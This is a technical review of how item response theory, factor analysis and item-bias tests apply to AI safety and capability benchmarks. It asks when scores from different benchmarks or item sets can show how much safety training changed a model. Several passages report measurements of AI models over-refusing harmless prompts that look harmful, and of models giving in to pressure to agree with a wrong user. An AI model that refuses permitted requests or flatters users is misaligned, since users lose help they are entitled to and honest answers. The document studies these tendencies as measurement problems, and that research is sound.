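Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected the largest dataset of this kind for safety. They gave 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to 192 chat models, ranging from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and recorded one answer per prompt from each model. After dropping unanswered items and items on which all the models scored the same, they had 5,067 left. They fitted the two-parameter logistic model to each benchmark separately, which gave each chat model up to eight latent scores.

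*Factor analysis* looks for a few underlying dimensions that would reproduce the correlations between such scores. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlations between their latent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | HarmBench with SORRY-Bench 0.89; either with OR-Bench-Hard −0.67 to −0.77 |
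| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. A strict model therefore tends to do well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, although both are considered safety benchmarks. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness.

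The benchmarks' labels are a poor guide to these groups. AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB are all meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet they are spread over all three factors. One possible reason is that grading differs between the groups. The four benchmarks in the first group use language models as graders, the two in the second use other kinds of automatic scoring, and the two in the third use simple text matching. Eight benchmarks are too few to tell how much of the separation comes from the graders and how much from the prompts. The distinction matters little to an evaluator who switches benchmarks, because the grader usually changes along with the prompts.

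The number of factors is also uncertain, since some statistical criteria favour three and others two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it well established only that there are at least two. They describe the factor names as summaries of which benchmarks group together, not as validated constructs.

Replacing one safety benchmark with another may change what the score measures. Models' latent scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, which just meets the 0.866 rule for concordances. Under the regression formula for prediction, knowing a model's score on HarmBench removes about 54% of the uncertainty about its score on SORRY-Bench. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.92 if the 134 models are independent, and from 0.80 to 0.94 if they are so closely related that they provide only as much information as 40 independent models. Knowing a model's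 score on AdvBench removes only about 19% of the uncertainty about its score on Health-ORSC, even though the two benchmarks share a factor. A developer who uses HarmBench before an intervention and Do-Not-Answer after it would be comparing scores on two nearly unrelated factors, and no equating method can correct for that.

Averages over several benchmarks have the same problem when the mix changes. Suppose a model scores 70% on HarmBench, 70% on SORRY-Bench and 60% on OR-Bench-Hard, and training then raises its refusal rate by 10 points on both harmful and harmless prompts. The scores become 80%, 80% and 50%, so the average rises from 66.7% to 70%. If the suite used after training leaves out OR-Bench-Hard, the average after training is 80%, and the reported gain is 13 points instead of 3.

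### Item parameters from fewer than 200 models

In a small sample of models, an item can happen to divide them perfectly, so that every model above some latent score passes and every model below it fails. A steeper logistic curve then always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their models into two random halves and fitting each half separately. On AdvBench, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept on average only 28% of it in the other half. On HarmBench, they kept 38%.

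Adding priors reduced the problem. Priors are starting assumptions that pull estimates away from extreme values unless the data strongly support those values. With priors, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, and the estimates for most other items hardly changed.

This matters for linking by the mean/mean method, which calculates the unit conversion A from the anchors' average discrimination. Suppose an evaluator picks as anchors the items that discriminated best in the first fit, and nothing about the items or the scale has changed. A should be 1, but on AdvBench it would come out at about 0.28 without priors and 0.68 with them, and a true gain of one logit would shrink to the same figure. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the anchors without looking at their estimated discrimination, or by choosing them with one set of models and estimating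 A with another.

The dataset also shows how well a few items can replace a whole benchmark. For each factor, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a test of 25 informative items and tried it on models they had not used to choose the items. The refusal-strictness test missed the full score by about 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for 25 random items. The advantage was smaller for truthfulness (4.1 compared with 4.8) and almost zero for contextual harm (6.5 compared with 6.7). Adaptive selection, which chooses each item based on the answers so far, needs only about ten items to estimate some of the benchmarks. But with 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

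Tests this short can detect large differences with little testing, but they are less good for measuring a small gain. If the errors before and after an intervention were independent, the difference between two scores on the refusal-strictness test would be off by about 4.7 × √2 = 6.6 points. Using the same 25 items both times would cancel some of that error, though it isn't clear how much. A few items can also change a short test's score a lot. If the training data contained close copies of five of the 25 items, the score could rise by up to 20 points, whereas five items make up less than 2% of the 296 that the researchers kept from HarmBench. They also warn that a test that reproduces the full score for today's models may not do so for future ones.

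### Several tendencies within HarmBench

A single benchmark can mix several tendencies, so even scores from different parts of the same benchmark may not be comparable. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford. Four of its datasets might measure this tendency, but the average pass rate was already 92% to 94% on three of them, which left only HarmBench, where the average was 67%. The data covered 81 models and 398 items, and a response passed only if two language models both gave it full marks.

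HarmBench has 199 standard items, which ask for something harmful directly, 99 contextual items, which embed the request in a longer scenario, and 100 copyright items, which ask the model to reproduce protected text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and used various statistical models, fitted to the rest, to predict them. The best model with a single latent score gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%. A model with a separate latent score for each item type raised this to 77%. It predicted better than the single-score model in all five random divisions of the data, and nearly as well as a model with seven scores, one for each subject area such as cybercrime or misinformation.

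Copyright items differ most clearly from the others. Their scores correlate at 0.45 with scores on standard items and 0.60 with scores on contextual items, while standard and contextual scores correlate at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training rather than on whether it recognises a harmful request. Even after they removed the copyright items, separate scores for standard and contextual items predicted better than a single score, though by a smaller margin.

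They then looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, using the Mantel–Haenszel procedure with three bands of latent score. To limit false alarms, they simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and set the cut-off so that only 5% of them produced any flags. When they matched the models on a single HarmBench score, 13 of the 398 items exceeded the cut-off. When they matched them on the score for the relevant item type, only one did. The same change in matching reduced the number of flags from a second method, based on logistic regression, from 17 to two.

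The 13 flags may have come from adding up different tendencies. Suppose copyright items make up a quarter of a test. One developer's models pass 90% of them and 60% of the rest, and another's pass 60% of them and 70% of the rest. Both get 67.5% overall, so an analyst who matches models on total score would treat them as equally safe. The copyright items would seem to favour the first developer and the other items would seem to favour the second, even if every item measured its own tendency equally well in both developers' models. Matching models on their scores within each item type removes these false differences.

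The other reading is that matching within types hides real differences. The copyright score comes from the same items that the analyst is testing. If one developer had trained its models to recognise the style of those prompts, their copyright score would go up and no single item would stand out. Stewart and colleagues say that their data can't rule this out.

The number of flags also makes the differences seem to disappear more completely than they did. A looser cut-off, which flags about 5% of unchanged items, flagged 94 items under the single score and 50 after matching within types. Chance alone would produce about 20. Matching within types therefore accounts for a large part of the developer differences, but probably not all of them.

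In a before-and-after comparison, both readings are reasons to report each item type separately and link it with its own anchors. Training that affects only copyright answers then changes the copyright score without distorting the others. We would need to test the model on new copyright requests written in a different style to know whether that change is genuine.

The same study shows that a gap in average scores is a poor guide to DIF. The OpenAI models averaged 86.6% and the Anthropic models 88.9%, yet 13 items were flagged for DIF between them. Models available only through their developers averaged 77.6% and those with roughly open weights averaged 50.7%, but no item exceeded the strict cut-off in that comparison.

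### Close scores that depend on the items

A few items with DIF may hardly affect a ranking of very different models, but they can determine the order of closely matched ones. Zheng and Yang (2026) tested this in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, using five capability benchmarks with response data from 1,823 to 5,000 models each. They grouped the models into five families, such as Llama and Qwen, and estimated how much each item favoured some families over others after allowing for ability.

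They then scored the models on the half of the items with the least family DIF, chosen to keep the full benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty levels. To avoid choosing items that suited the models under test, they split the models into two groups by uploader (a person or organisation), used one group to choose the items and scored the other. The table shows how often two models from different families swapped places when their full-benchmark scores were within one percentage point of each other. It compares this half with random halves that had the same mix.

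| Benchmark | Swaps on the low-DIF half | Median swaps on random halves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, when two models had close scores on the full benchmark, the one ahead was only slightly more likely than not to be ahead on the low-DIF half. Yet the overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped order. On WinoGrande, unlike the other benchmarks, choosing the low-DIF items changed no more close comparisons than choosing items at random, even though its items also favoured particular families and did so consistently in both groups of uploaders.

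A model before and after safety training is more like a pair of models from the same family. Those pairs also swapped order more often on the low-DIF half than on random halves, by about 10 percentage points on the four affected benchmarks. An evaluator should therefore put little weight on a gain of less than a point if the second score comes from a different selection of items. Zheng and Yang don't claim that the low-DIF order is correct. Their benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the figures may differ for safety items.

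The cause of the family differences is unknown. Two language models labelled matched pairs of items, one with strong DIF and one without, and were not told which was which. No type of content reliably distinguished the two groups, so an evaluator can't count on spotting items with strong DIF by reading them.

### The same prompts in other languages

Translated benchmarks can show whether items keep their meaning, because translation is supposed to change only the language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares item parameters for about 100 models of under 20 billion parameters on a mathematics test in 11 languages and a general knowledge test in seven. Items' difficulty rankings were fairly similar across languages, with an agreement of 0.53 for mathematics on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agreement for discrimination was only 0.19. Within a language, estimates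 from two halves of the models agreed well, so random error doesn't explain the difference.

Many individual items also shifted in difficulty. The study put each language on the English scale using the quarter of items whose difficulty rank was most stable, then tested the rest. On average, 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the knowledge items showed significant DIF relative to English. For Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. Methods that assume most items are stable, such as the median shift, could therefore give wrong results for some languages.

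For safety prompts, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They gave each version ten times to 61 configurations of 16 models, where a configuration is a model with particular sampling settings. That produced about 1.9 million responses. Their equation splits the log odds of a safe response into five parts:

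α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in the language in question. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the language's overall difficulty is γ, and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. A τ other than zero is DIF. (The α outside the brackets is the prompt's discrimination.)

An evaluator could use the same equation with "before" and "after" in place of the languages. In either case, the responses alone can't separate γ from a shift in every τ, so Zhang and colleagues needed anchors. The usual purification removed every prompt, because none worked the same way in all ten languages. They instead used the 40 prompts that seemed to differ least from how they worked in English, and let their τ values differ slightly from zero.

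They tested this method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had DIF. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF.

| Prompts with DIF | Anchors with DIF, if some prompts became easier and as many harder | Anchors with DIF, if all affected prompts became harder |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 40% | 2% | 34% |
| 50% | 4% | 60% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to safety training, which will probably make most affected prompts easier. When half the prompts shift in the same direction, the method is worse than choosing anchors at random, because it starts to classify the changed prompts as stable.

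Bad translations had changed some items in the real data. One prompt about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming a car, which no longer tests whether a model will help with theft. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as an American racial slur that means little elsewhere. The most extreme cases also depended on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with other languages, the lists of the 100 most extreme cases for any two reference languages overlapped, on average, by only a little more than half.

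Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional, which seems to contradict the studies of HarmBench and of the eight benchmarks. They base this on the ratio of the variation explained by the first dimension to that explained by the second, which they required to be at least 3. The ratio was 7.4 on MultiJail and 3.3 on a second dataset, XSafety. They call the XSafety result borderline.

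The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a high ratio doesn't rule out two distinct tendencies. If half of a long test measured one tendency and half another, and the two correlated at 0.785 as HarmBench's standard and contextual scores do, the ratio would be about

(1 + 0.785) / (1 − 0.785) = 8.3

MultiJail also gives credit only for refusals, so it can't show how refusing harmful requests conflicts with answering harmless ones. And 16 models are too few to show many separate dimensions. One latent score may summarize MultiJail well enough to rank these models, but a developer who changes how a model handles one kind of request could still change its scores on some items and not others.

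### Prompt settings as groups

The wording and format around an item can also change how it works. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, treats each combination of prompt settings as a group of test-takers. It covers 6,005 combinations for five models with public weights, varying features such as the order and format of the answer options. Its statistical model, PrismEval, gives each setting a general effect and lets individual tasks deviate from it. Scores depended strongly on the prompt settings, more so for some models than others. The difficulty of a few tasks also deviated from the general effect, which the thesis attributes to ambiguous wording.

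Groups such as boys and girls can differ in ability without changing the test, but the thesis points out that a prompt setting may make a task harder and change the model's capability at the same time. This is a problem when the intervention is itself a new system prompt. For example, an instruction to consider the user's intentions may make a model more careful in general, or it may only change how the model reads certain ambiguous items. If an evaluator also changes the format of the items, the evaluator can't tell from the responses which change was responsible. Evaluators can easily avoid this by testing both system prompts with the same item format.

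### Differently trained models and small, related samples

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that we can't assume measurement invariance even between two language models. Their example is MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Raising a model's accuracy on law by ten points would add about 1.3 points to its total score, while the same gain in chemistry would add 0.2. They find it absurd to say that training on legal questions makes a model more generally intelligent, so the total can't mean the same thing for models with different training.

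The objection applies to safety training too, since a developer may add many examples of one hazard and few of another. The versions of a model before and after training share most of their history, unlike two models from different companies, but that doesn't help if the training prompts resemble the test prompts. A better reply is that a comparison needs only enough trustworthy anchors for each tendency, not invariance in every item, and an evaluator can look for evidence that the anchors are trustworthy. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, which requires less than measuring how much safer a model has become.

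They also ask what population a sample of models represents. School tests have a defined population, such as all 15-year-olds in a country. The Open LLM Leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variations on a few originals. In 2026, Preston Botter, a co-author of the HarmBench study, published a list of eight open problems with benchmarks as measurement systems. Stewart and colleagues cite it on how hard it is to estimate item parameters and choose anchors when groups of models are small and related. Zheng and Yang cite a 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues for the finding that standard estimation methods can be unreliable with few models or when abilities aren't normally distributed.

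Researchers have several partial answers to this. Priors made the discrimination estimates for safety items more stable, though the most discriminating items still lost a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination in new models. Zheng and Yang used at most five models per uploader in each family to estimate DIF, and only one in the rankings. They repeated the analysis with nine other selections of models, including one that excluded models whose names marked them as derivatives, and the same four benchmarks showed extra swaps every time. A few prolific uploaders are therefore unlikely to have produced the result. But different uploaders often start from the same original model, so limiting the number of models per uploader doesn't make the models independent.

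Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with one configuration of each of their 16 models and got nearly the same ranking. This supports the ranking, but it also means the other 45 configurations added little. Latent scores for configurations of the same model correlated at 0.997, so by the formula for related test-takers, the 61 configurations carried about as much information as 16 independent ones.

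The HarmBench audit is more exposed to this problem because its simulated datasets assume that models respond independently once their latent scores are known. If the 11 Anthropic models share habits from a common training process, they will agree more often than the simulated models do, and the cut-off will flag too many items. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the count of 13 flagged items. They used simple tests because fitting separate item parameters for each developer would require even more data, but they note that the simple tests still have this problem.

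The sample of models can also change unnoticed, because a company can alter a hosted model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested some of the hosted models after two months and found one that scored differently on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items, compared with the roughly 2% expected from ordinary variation. An evaluator who uses hosted models as a reference panel should therefore run both test forms at about the same time, rather than reuse earlier results for the old form.

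### From differences between models to the effect of training

Even a large, independent sample of existing models wouldn't show what an intervention does. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differ in training data, size, release date and much else besides safety training, so when an item favours one company's models, we can't tell which difference is responsible. Zheng and Yang make the same point about model families, whose labels combine differences in design, training, data and the habits of the people who upload the models.

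Correlations across models are no better at predicting an intervention's effects. Suppose three models pass 60%, 75% and 90% of HarmBench and 80%, 65% and 50% of OR-Bench-Hard. The correlation is −1, because the models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Now suppose a new training method raises all six scores by five points. Both kinds of behaviour improve in every model, but the correlation is still −1. The correlation reflects differences between the models that came from earlier training decisions.

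An item that works the same way in two companies' models may still work differently after a particular intervention. For example, the new training data might contain several close copies of the item, when neither company had trained on anything like it before. An item that shows differential item functioning (DIF) between companies, on the other hand, may be unaffected by the training and serve well as an anchor. Response data from existing models can suggest which items belong together and how difficult they are, but can't establish which items will work as anchors for a new intervention.

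To learn whether the safety data made an item shift relative to the others, the developer has to run an experiment. Sühr and colleagues see this as an advantage of AI research over psychology, because a researcher can change one thing about a model and keep the rest the same. A developer can train one copy of a model on the safety data and another on the same amount of neutral data, then give both the same items. If the copies differ only in the safety data, any shift in one item relative to the others is due to those data or to chance.

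## Linking trials on AI benchmarks: how well scores carry over

Several research groups have built scales for comparing AI scores from different item sets. Most of them wanted to make testing cheaper or track progress over longer periods, so they mainly checked whether their scale ranks models correctly. A developer who has trained a model to be safer needs to know how much the model changed, and a scale that ranks models correctly can still misstate that amount.

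Suppose four models would score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on form Y, and a link predicts 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%. The predicted order is correct, but every ten-point gap has shrunk to five. The usual measure of agreement is *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, as they are here, and about 0 when they are unrelated. It also falls only slightly when neighbours swap places. If ten models swap in pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, the rank correlation is still 0.94. A model before and after safety training may well be such a pair, so a link could reverse their order and still have a high rank correlation.

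### How well different items agree on a ranking

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested whether a few items can reproduce the ranking from a whole safety benchmark. They set aside ten models at random, fitted the two-parameter model to the others, and ranked the ten by their latent scores on a small subset of items. They compared this ranking with the full benchmark's and averaged the results over 70 to 100 random choices of the ten models.

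When an adaptive procedure chose the items for each model, six of the 5,694 harmful prompts in AIR-Bench 2024 were enough to give a rank correlation of 0.91. HarmBench needed 17 of its 400 items to reach 0.90, though 17 random items did just as well. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 items, adaptive selection reached only 0.82 with more than 3,000 items, while random selection reached 0.97. This may be partly because only 19 models were left to calibrate that benchmark.

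Spagliardi and colleagues report agreement only as rank correlations, so their results don't show how far any model's score was off. Six items are enough to sort models that range from very unsafe to very safe, but too few to detect a ten-point gain, because a pass rate near 50% on six items has a standard error of 20 points.

A subset also shares its items with the full benchmark, which makes some agreement inevitable. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, instead compared separate halves of the same benchmark. They used Open LLM Leaderboard data on how more than 3,000 language models responded to five capability benchmarks. To keep the fitting manageable, they divided each benchmark into groups of at least 100 items, fitted a three-parameter model to each group, and linked the groups by the mean/sigma method. They could link the groups through the language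 models because each had answered every item.

The two halves ranked models almost identically. Averaged over ten random divisions, the rank correlation was between 0.977 and 0.996 for latent scores and between 0.943 and 0.994 for the percentage correct. This is good evidence that random halves of a large benchmark are interchangeable for ranking models.

Scores agreed less well between two different benchmarks on the same subject. The rank correlation between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the elementary mathematics questions in MMLU was 0.50 for the percentage correct and 0.74 for latent scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.74 means that about 23% of pairs of models change order from one test to the other. Using latent scores raised the correlation between college and high school chemistry from 0.44 to 0.90. Item response theory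 helped in both cases, but agreement still depended on which two tests were compared.

### Predicting a score in percentage points

Some trials also measured errors in points, which are more useful for an intervention study. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, studied a suite that gains a new dataset from time to time, so that models tested in different years have answered different items. Their method is the fixed-parameter approach from educational testing, extended to several latent scores at once. The chance that a model passes item i is

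P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵢ · θ + dᵢ)))

where θ is now a list of latent scores, aᵢ lists how strongly the item depends on each of them, and dᵢ is larger for easier items.

The researchers first fit this equation to the reference models' responses on one dataset. They sort the items into clusters with similar parameters and keep the most typical item from each cluster as an anchor. For a second dataset, they estimate the item parameters while holding the old anchors' parameters fixed, which puts the new items on the old scale. They then pick anchors from the new dataset in the same way. To score a new model, they run it on all the anchors collected so far, estimate θ, and calculate its expected score on the full datasets.

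They tested this on six Open LLM Leaderboard datasets with 395 models, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU with 428 models, adding the datasets in random order. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error didn't grow as they added datasets. Refitting all the items together at every step took more computation and was no more accurate. The table shows the rank correlations with the full evaluation for the six datasets.

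| Items per dataset | Percentage correct on random items | Fixed anchor parameters | Refitting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On MMLU, all three methods reached 0.98 with 100 anchor items per subject. This is less impressive because some subjects have only 100 questions, so for those subjects the anchors make up the whole test.

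Errors were substantially larger when Habba and colleagues used the items with the highest discrimination as anchors instead of typical items from each cluster. This fits Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' finding that the items that discriminate best in one group of models lose much of that advantage in another.

An average error of 2.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.1 if the errors are normally distributed. If the errors before and after an intervention were independent, the difference between the two predictions would have a standard error of 4.4 points, so a ten-point gain would have a 95% interval from about 1 to 19. The errors for two versions of one model are probably similar and would partly cancel, but Habba and colleagues didn't test such pairs.

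Their test models had also answered anchors from the new dataset, whereas the original model in the running example was given no items from form Y. The error of 2 to 3 points therefore measures how well 100 items represent a dataset, not how well a link predicts a model's score on a form it hasn't taken. For comparison, if a model passes 70% of a large dataset, its score on 100 random items would differ from 70% by 3.7 points on average.

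Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, come closer to the problem of the missing score. They linked 38 capability benchmarks that share no items, using only the overall scores of 179 models that had each taken at least four of them. Their equation treats a whole benchmark like a single item:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale's zero and unit by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope, α, to 1. They had 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

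To check the fit, they repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions explained 86% of the variation in scores, with a mean squared error of 0.0098. The typical error was therefore

√0.0098 ≈ 0.10

or ten percentage points, as large as the whole gain in the running example. Some of the error comes from the data, because many of the scores came from outside sources that had tested models in different ways. Some comes from real specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A single number for capability can't represent such differences.

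Difficulty estimates are especially uncertain for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models do well on them yet.

The scale works much better for long trends. The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, and when Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times, 95% of the estimates of this rate fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Errors for individual models largely cancel in a trend across many models, but an intervention study usually depends on one model.

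Even with many models, a change in the trend was hard to identify. Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a steady rate and looked for a point where the rate had at least doubled. Their procedure wrongly found one in 38% of the simulations. They recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations for further study.

### The same models on METR's old and new tasks

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, ran unchanged models on its old and new test sets when it revised its collection of mostly software tasks. METR reports a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 it expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and moved its tests to different software. It then estimated new time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Here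 are seven of them:

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven models are in the same order on both sets, so the rank correlation is 1, but the gaps between them changed greatly. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. If someone had modified GPT-5 and compared its horizon on the old tasks before the change with its horizon on the new tasks afterward, they would have seen a gain of about 55% even if the modification did nothing.

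No single correction would fix this, because the estimates fell for weaker models and rose for stronger ones. The estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

METR also tried to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software. It reran five models on the old tasks with the new software, and the changes in their horizons ranged from −35% to +34%. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, though METR attributes most of the overall changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

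METR's results for o3 show how hard it is to separate the effect of new software from the effect of new tasks. On the old tasks, changing the software lowered o3's time horizon from 94 to 78 minutes, and changing the tasks then raised it to 119. In this order, the software effect is −17% and the task effect is +53%. But METR also ran o3 on the new tasks with the old software and got 116 minutes. If the tasks change first, the task effect is +23% and the software effect is +3%. When an evaluator changes two parts of a test at once, even measuring all four combinations may not show clearly how much each change contributed, especially when each measurement is noisy.

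The new estimates generally lie within METR's old confidence intervals. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas METR kept 155 of the old 170, 102 of them unchanged. METR didn't use a strict rule to select the new tasks, and it thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Some of the other 19 models were no longer publicly available. METR could include two retired models only because it had run them on the new tasks before they were retired.

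Analysis choices can also change the estimates. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones, although the tasks and the models' answers were the same. Such choices matter more as models begin to pass nearly all the tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks were getting harder to measure.

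Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes and raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how difficult METR's 228 tasks were for 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but climbed steadily for longer ones. The first tenfold gain is therefore much easier than the second. An evaluator comparing the effects of two interventions on different models has to check that equal steps on the scale mean equal improvement.

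### Adding new items for safer models

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, tested linking on behaviour that safety training is meant to change. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, uses a separate scale for each of four tendencies: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones that look harmful, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure to agree with a user who is wrong. Each item combines a simple request with up to three features that make it harder, such as role-play.

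A panel of nine models with public weights answered every item 40 times. Wang and colleagues kept as anchors the items that at least one panel model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 per scale. They then estimated the anchors' difficulties with a Rasch model. To score a new model, they have it answer anchors and estimate its latent score with those difficulties held fixed. If the score falls outside the panel's range, a search program writes about 50 new items that the model passes roughly half the time. The panel also answers these items, which puts them on the old scale. The researchers then estimate the new model's score again.

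Leaving any one model out of the panel changed that model's own latent score by at most 0.08 logits, which is small compared with the 0.25-logit effect in the running example. Individual item difficulties were less stable. The 5% that moved most shifted by at least 0.34 to 0.52 logits, depending on the scale, and the median shift was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance alone would produce under the Rasch model. So the items aren't equally hard for every model, but with hundreds of anchors most of these differences average out.

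The harder test used five models from families that were not in the panel. In 7 of the 20 combinations of model and scale, the new model fell outside the panel's range. On harmful requests, three of the five were safer than every panel model. Safety training could easily push a model out of range in the same way. The "before" score would then be based on well-matched items, but the "after" score would not.

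Wang and colleagues estimated each model's latent score twice, once from all the anchors and once from an adaptive test that uses only some of them. Within the panel's range, the two estimates differed by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average, depending on the scale. Outside that range, the average difference was as high as 0.74 logits. They then generated new items for six of the seven cases outside the range, which cut the average difference in those six from 0.68 to 0.31 logits.

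In one of the six, the two estimates still differed by 0.61 logits, enough to turn a pass rate of 80% into 88%. The reported standard errors were only 0.02 to 0.05 logits. They were calculated as if the item difficulties were known and the Rasch model were correct, so they leave out most of the uncertainty that comes from changing the items.

Two of the five models make a rough before-and-after pair, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Microsoft's phi-4 after further training in reasoning. Subtracting their latent scores gives these changes, in logits, before any new items:

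| Tendency | Change on all anchors | Change on the adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −0.41 | −0.65 |
| Answering harmless requests | −0.93 | −1.49 |
| Following detailed instructions | +1.20 | +1.38 |
| Resisting pressure to agree | +1.78 | +0.68 |

All four tendencies change in the same direction on both sets of items. But on the adaptive test, the drop in refusals of harmful requests is more than 1.5 times as large as on the other set, and the gain in resisting pressure is less than half as large. Adding new items for Phi-4-reasoning-plus brought the two estimates of the gain in resisting pressure closer together, to 1.61 and 1.25 logits. These data would support a claim that the training made phi-4 better at resisting pressure, but the size of the improvement is quite uncertain.

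### From ordinary models to a newly trained one

All of these methods estimate item parameters on one set of models and apply them to others. Li and colleagues tested this step with ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. When they split the models at random, the predicted percentage correct was off by 3.2 points on average. The error rose to 4.4 points when they estimated the parameters without the 321 models in the Mixtral family and then tested those models, and also when they used models released before May 2024 for estimation and tested later ones. For the later models, the average error in latent scores rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126.

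These increases are modest, but an average absolute error doesn't show the direction of the errors. Suppose a calibration gives ordinary models the right score on average but overestimates models with a new kind of training by three points. A before-and-after comparison would show all three points as an effect of the training. Errors of the same size in random directions would distort the results less across a series of interventions.

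The latent-score comparison has another weakness because Li and colleagues used the same item parameters for the short test and the whole set of items. If those parameters were wrong for the newer models, the two estimates could agree and both be wrong. The predictions of percentage correct are a better check because the researchers compared them with the models' actual scores.

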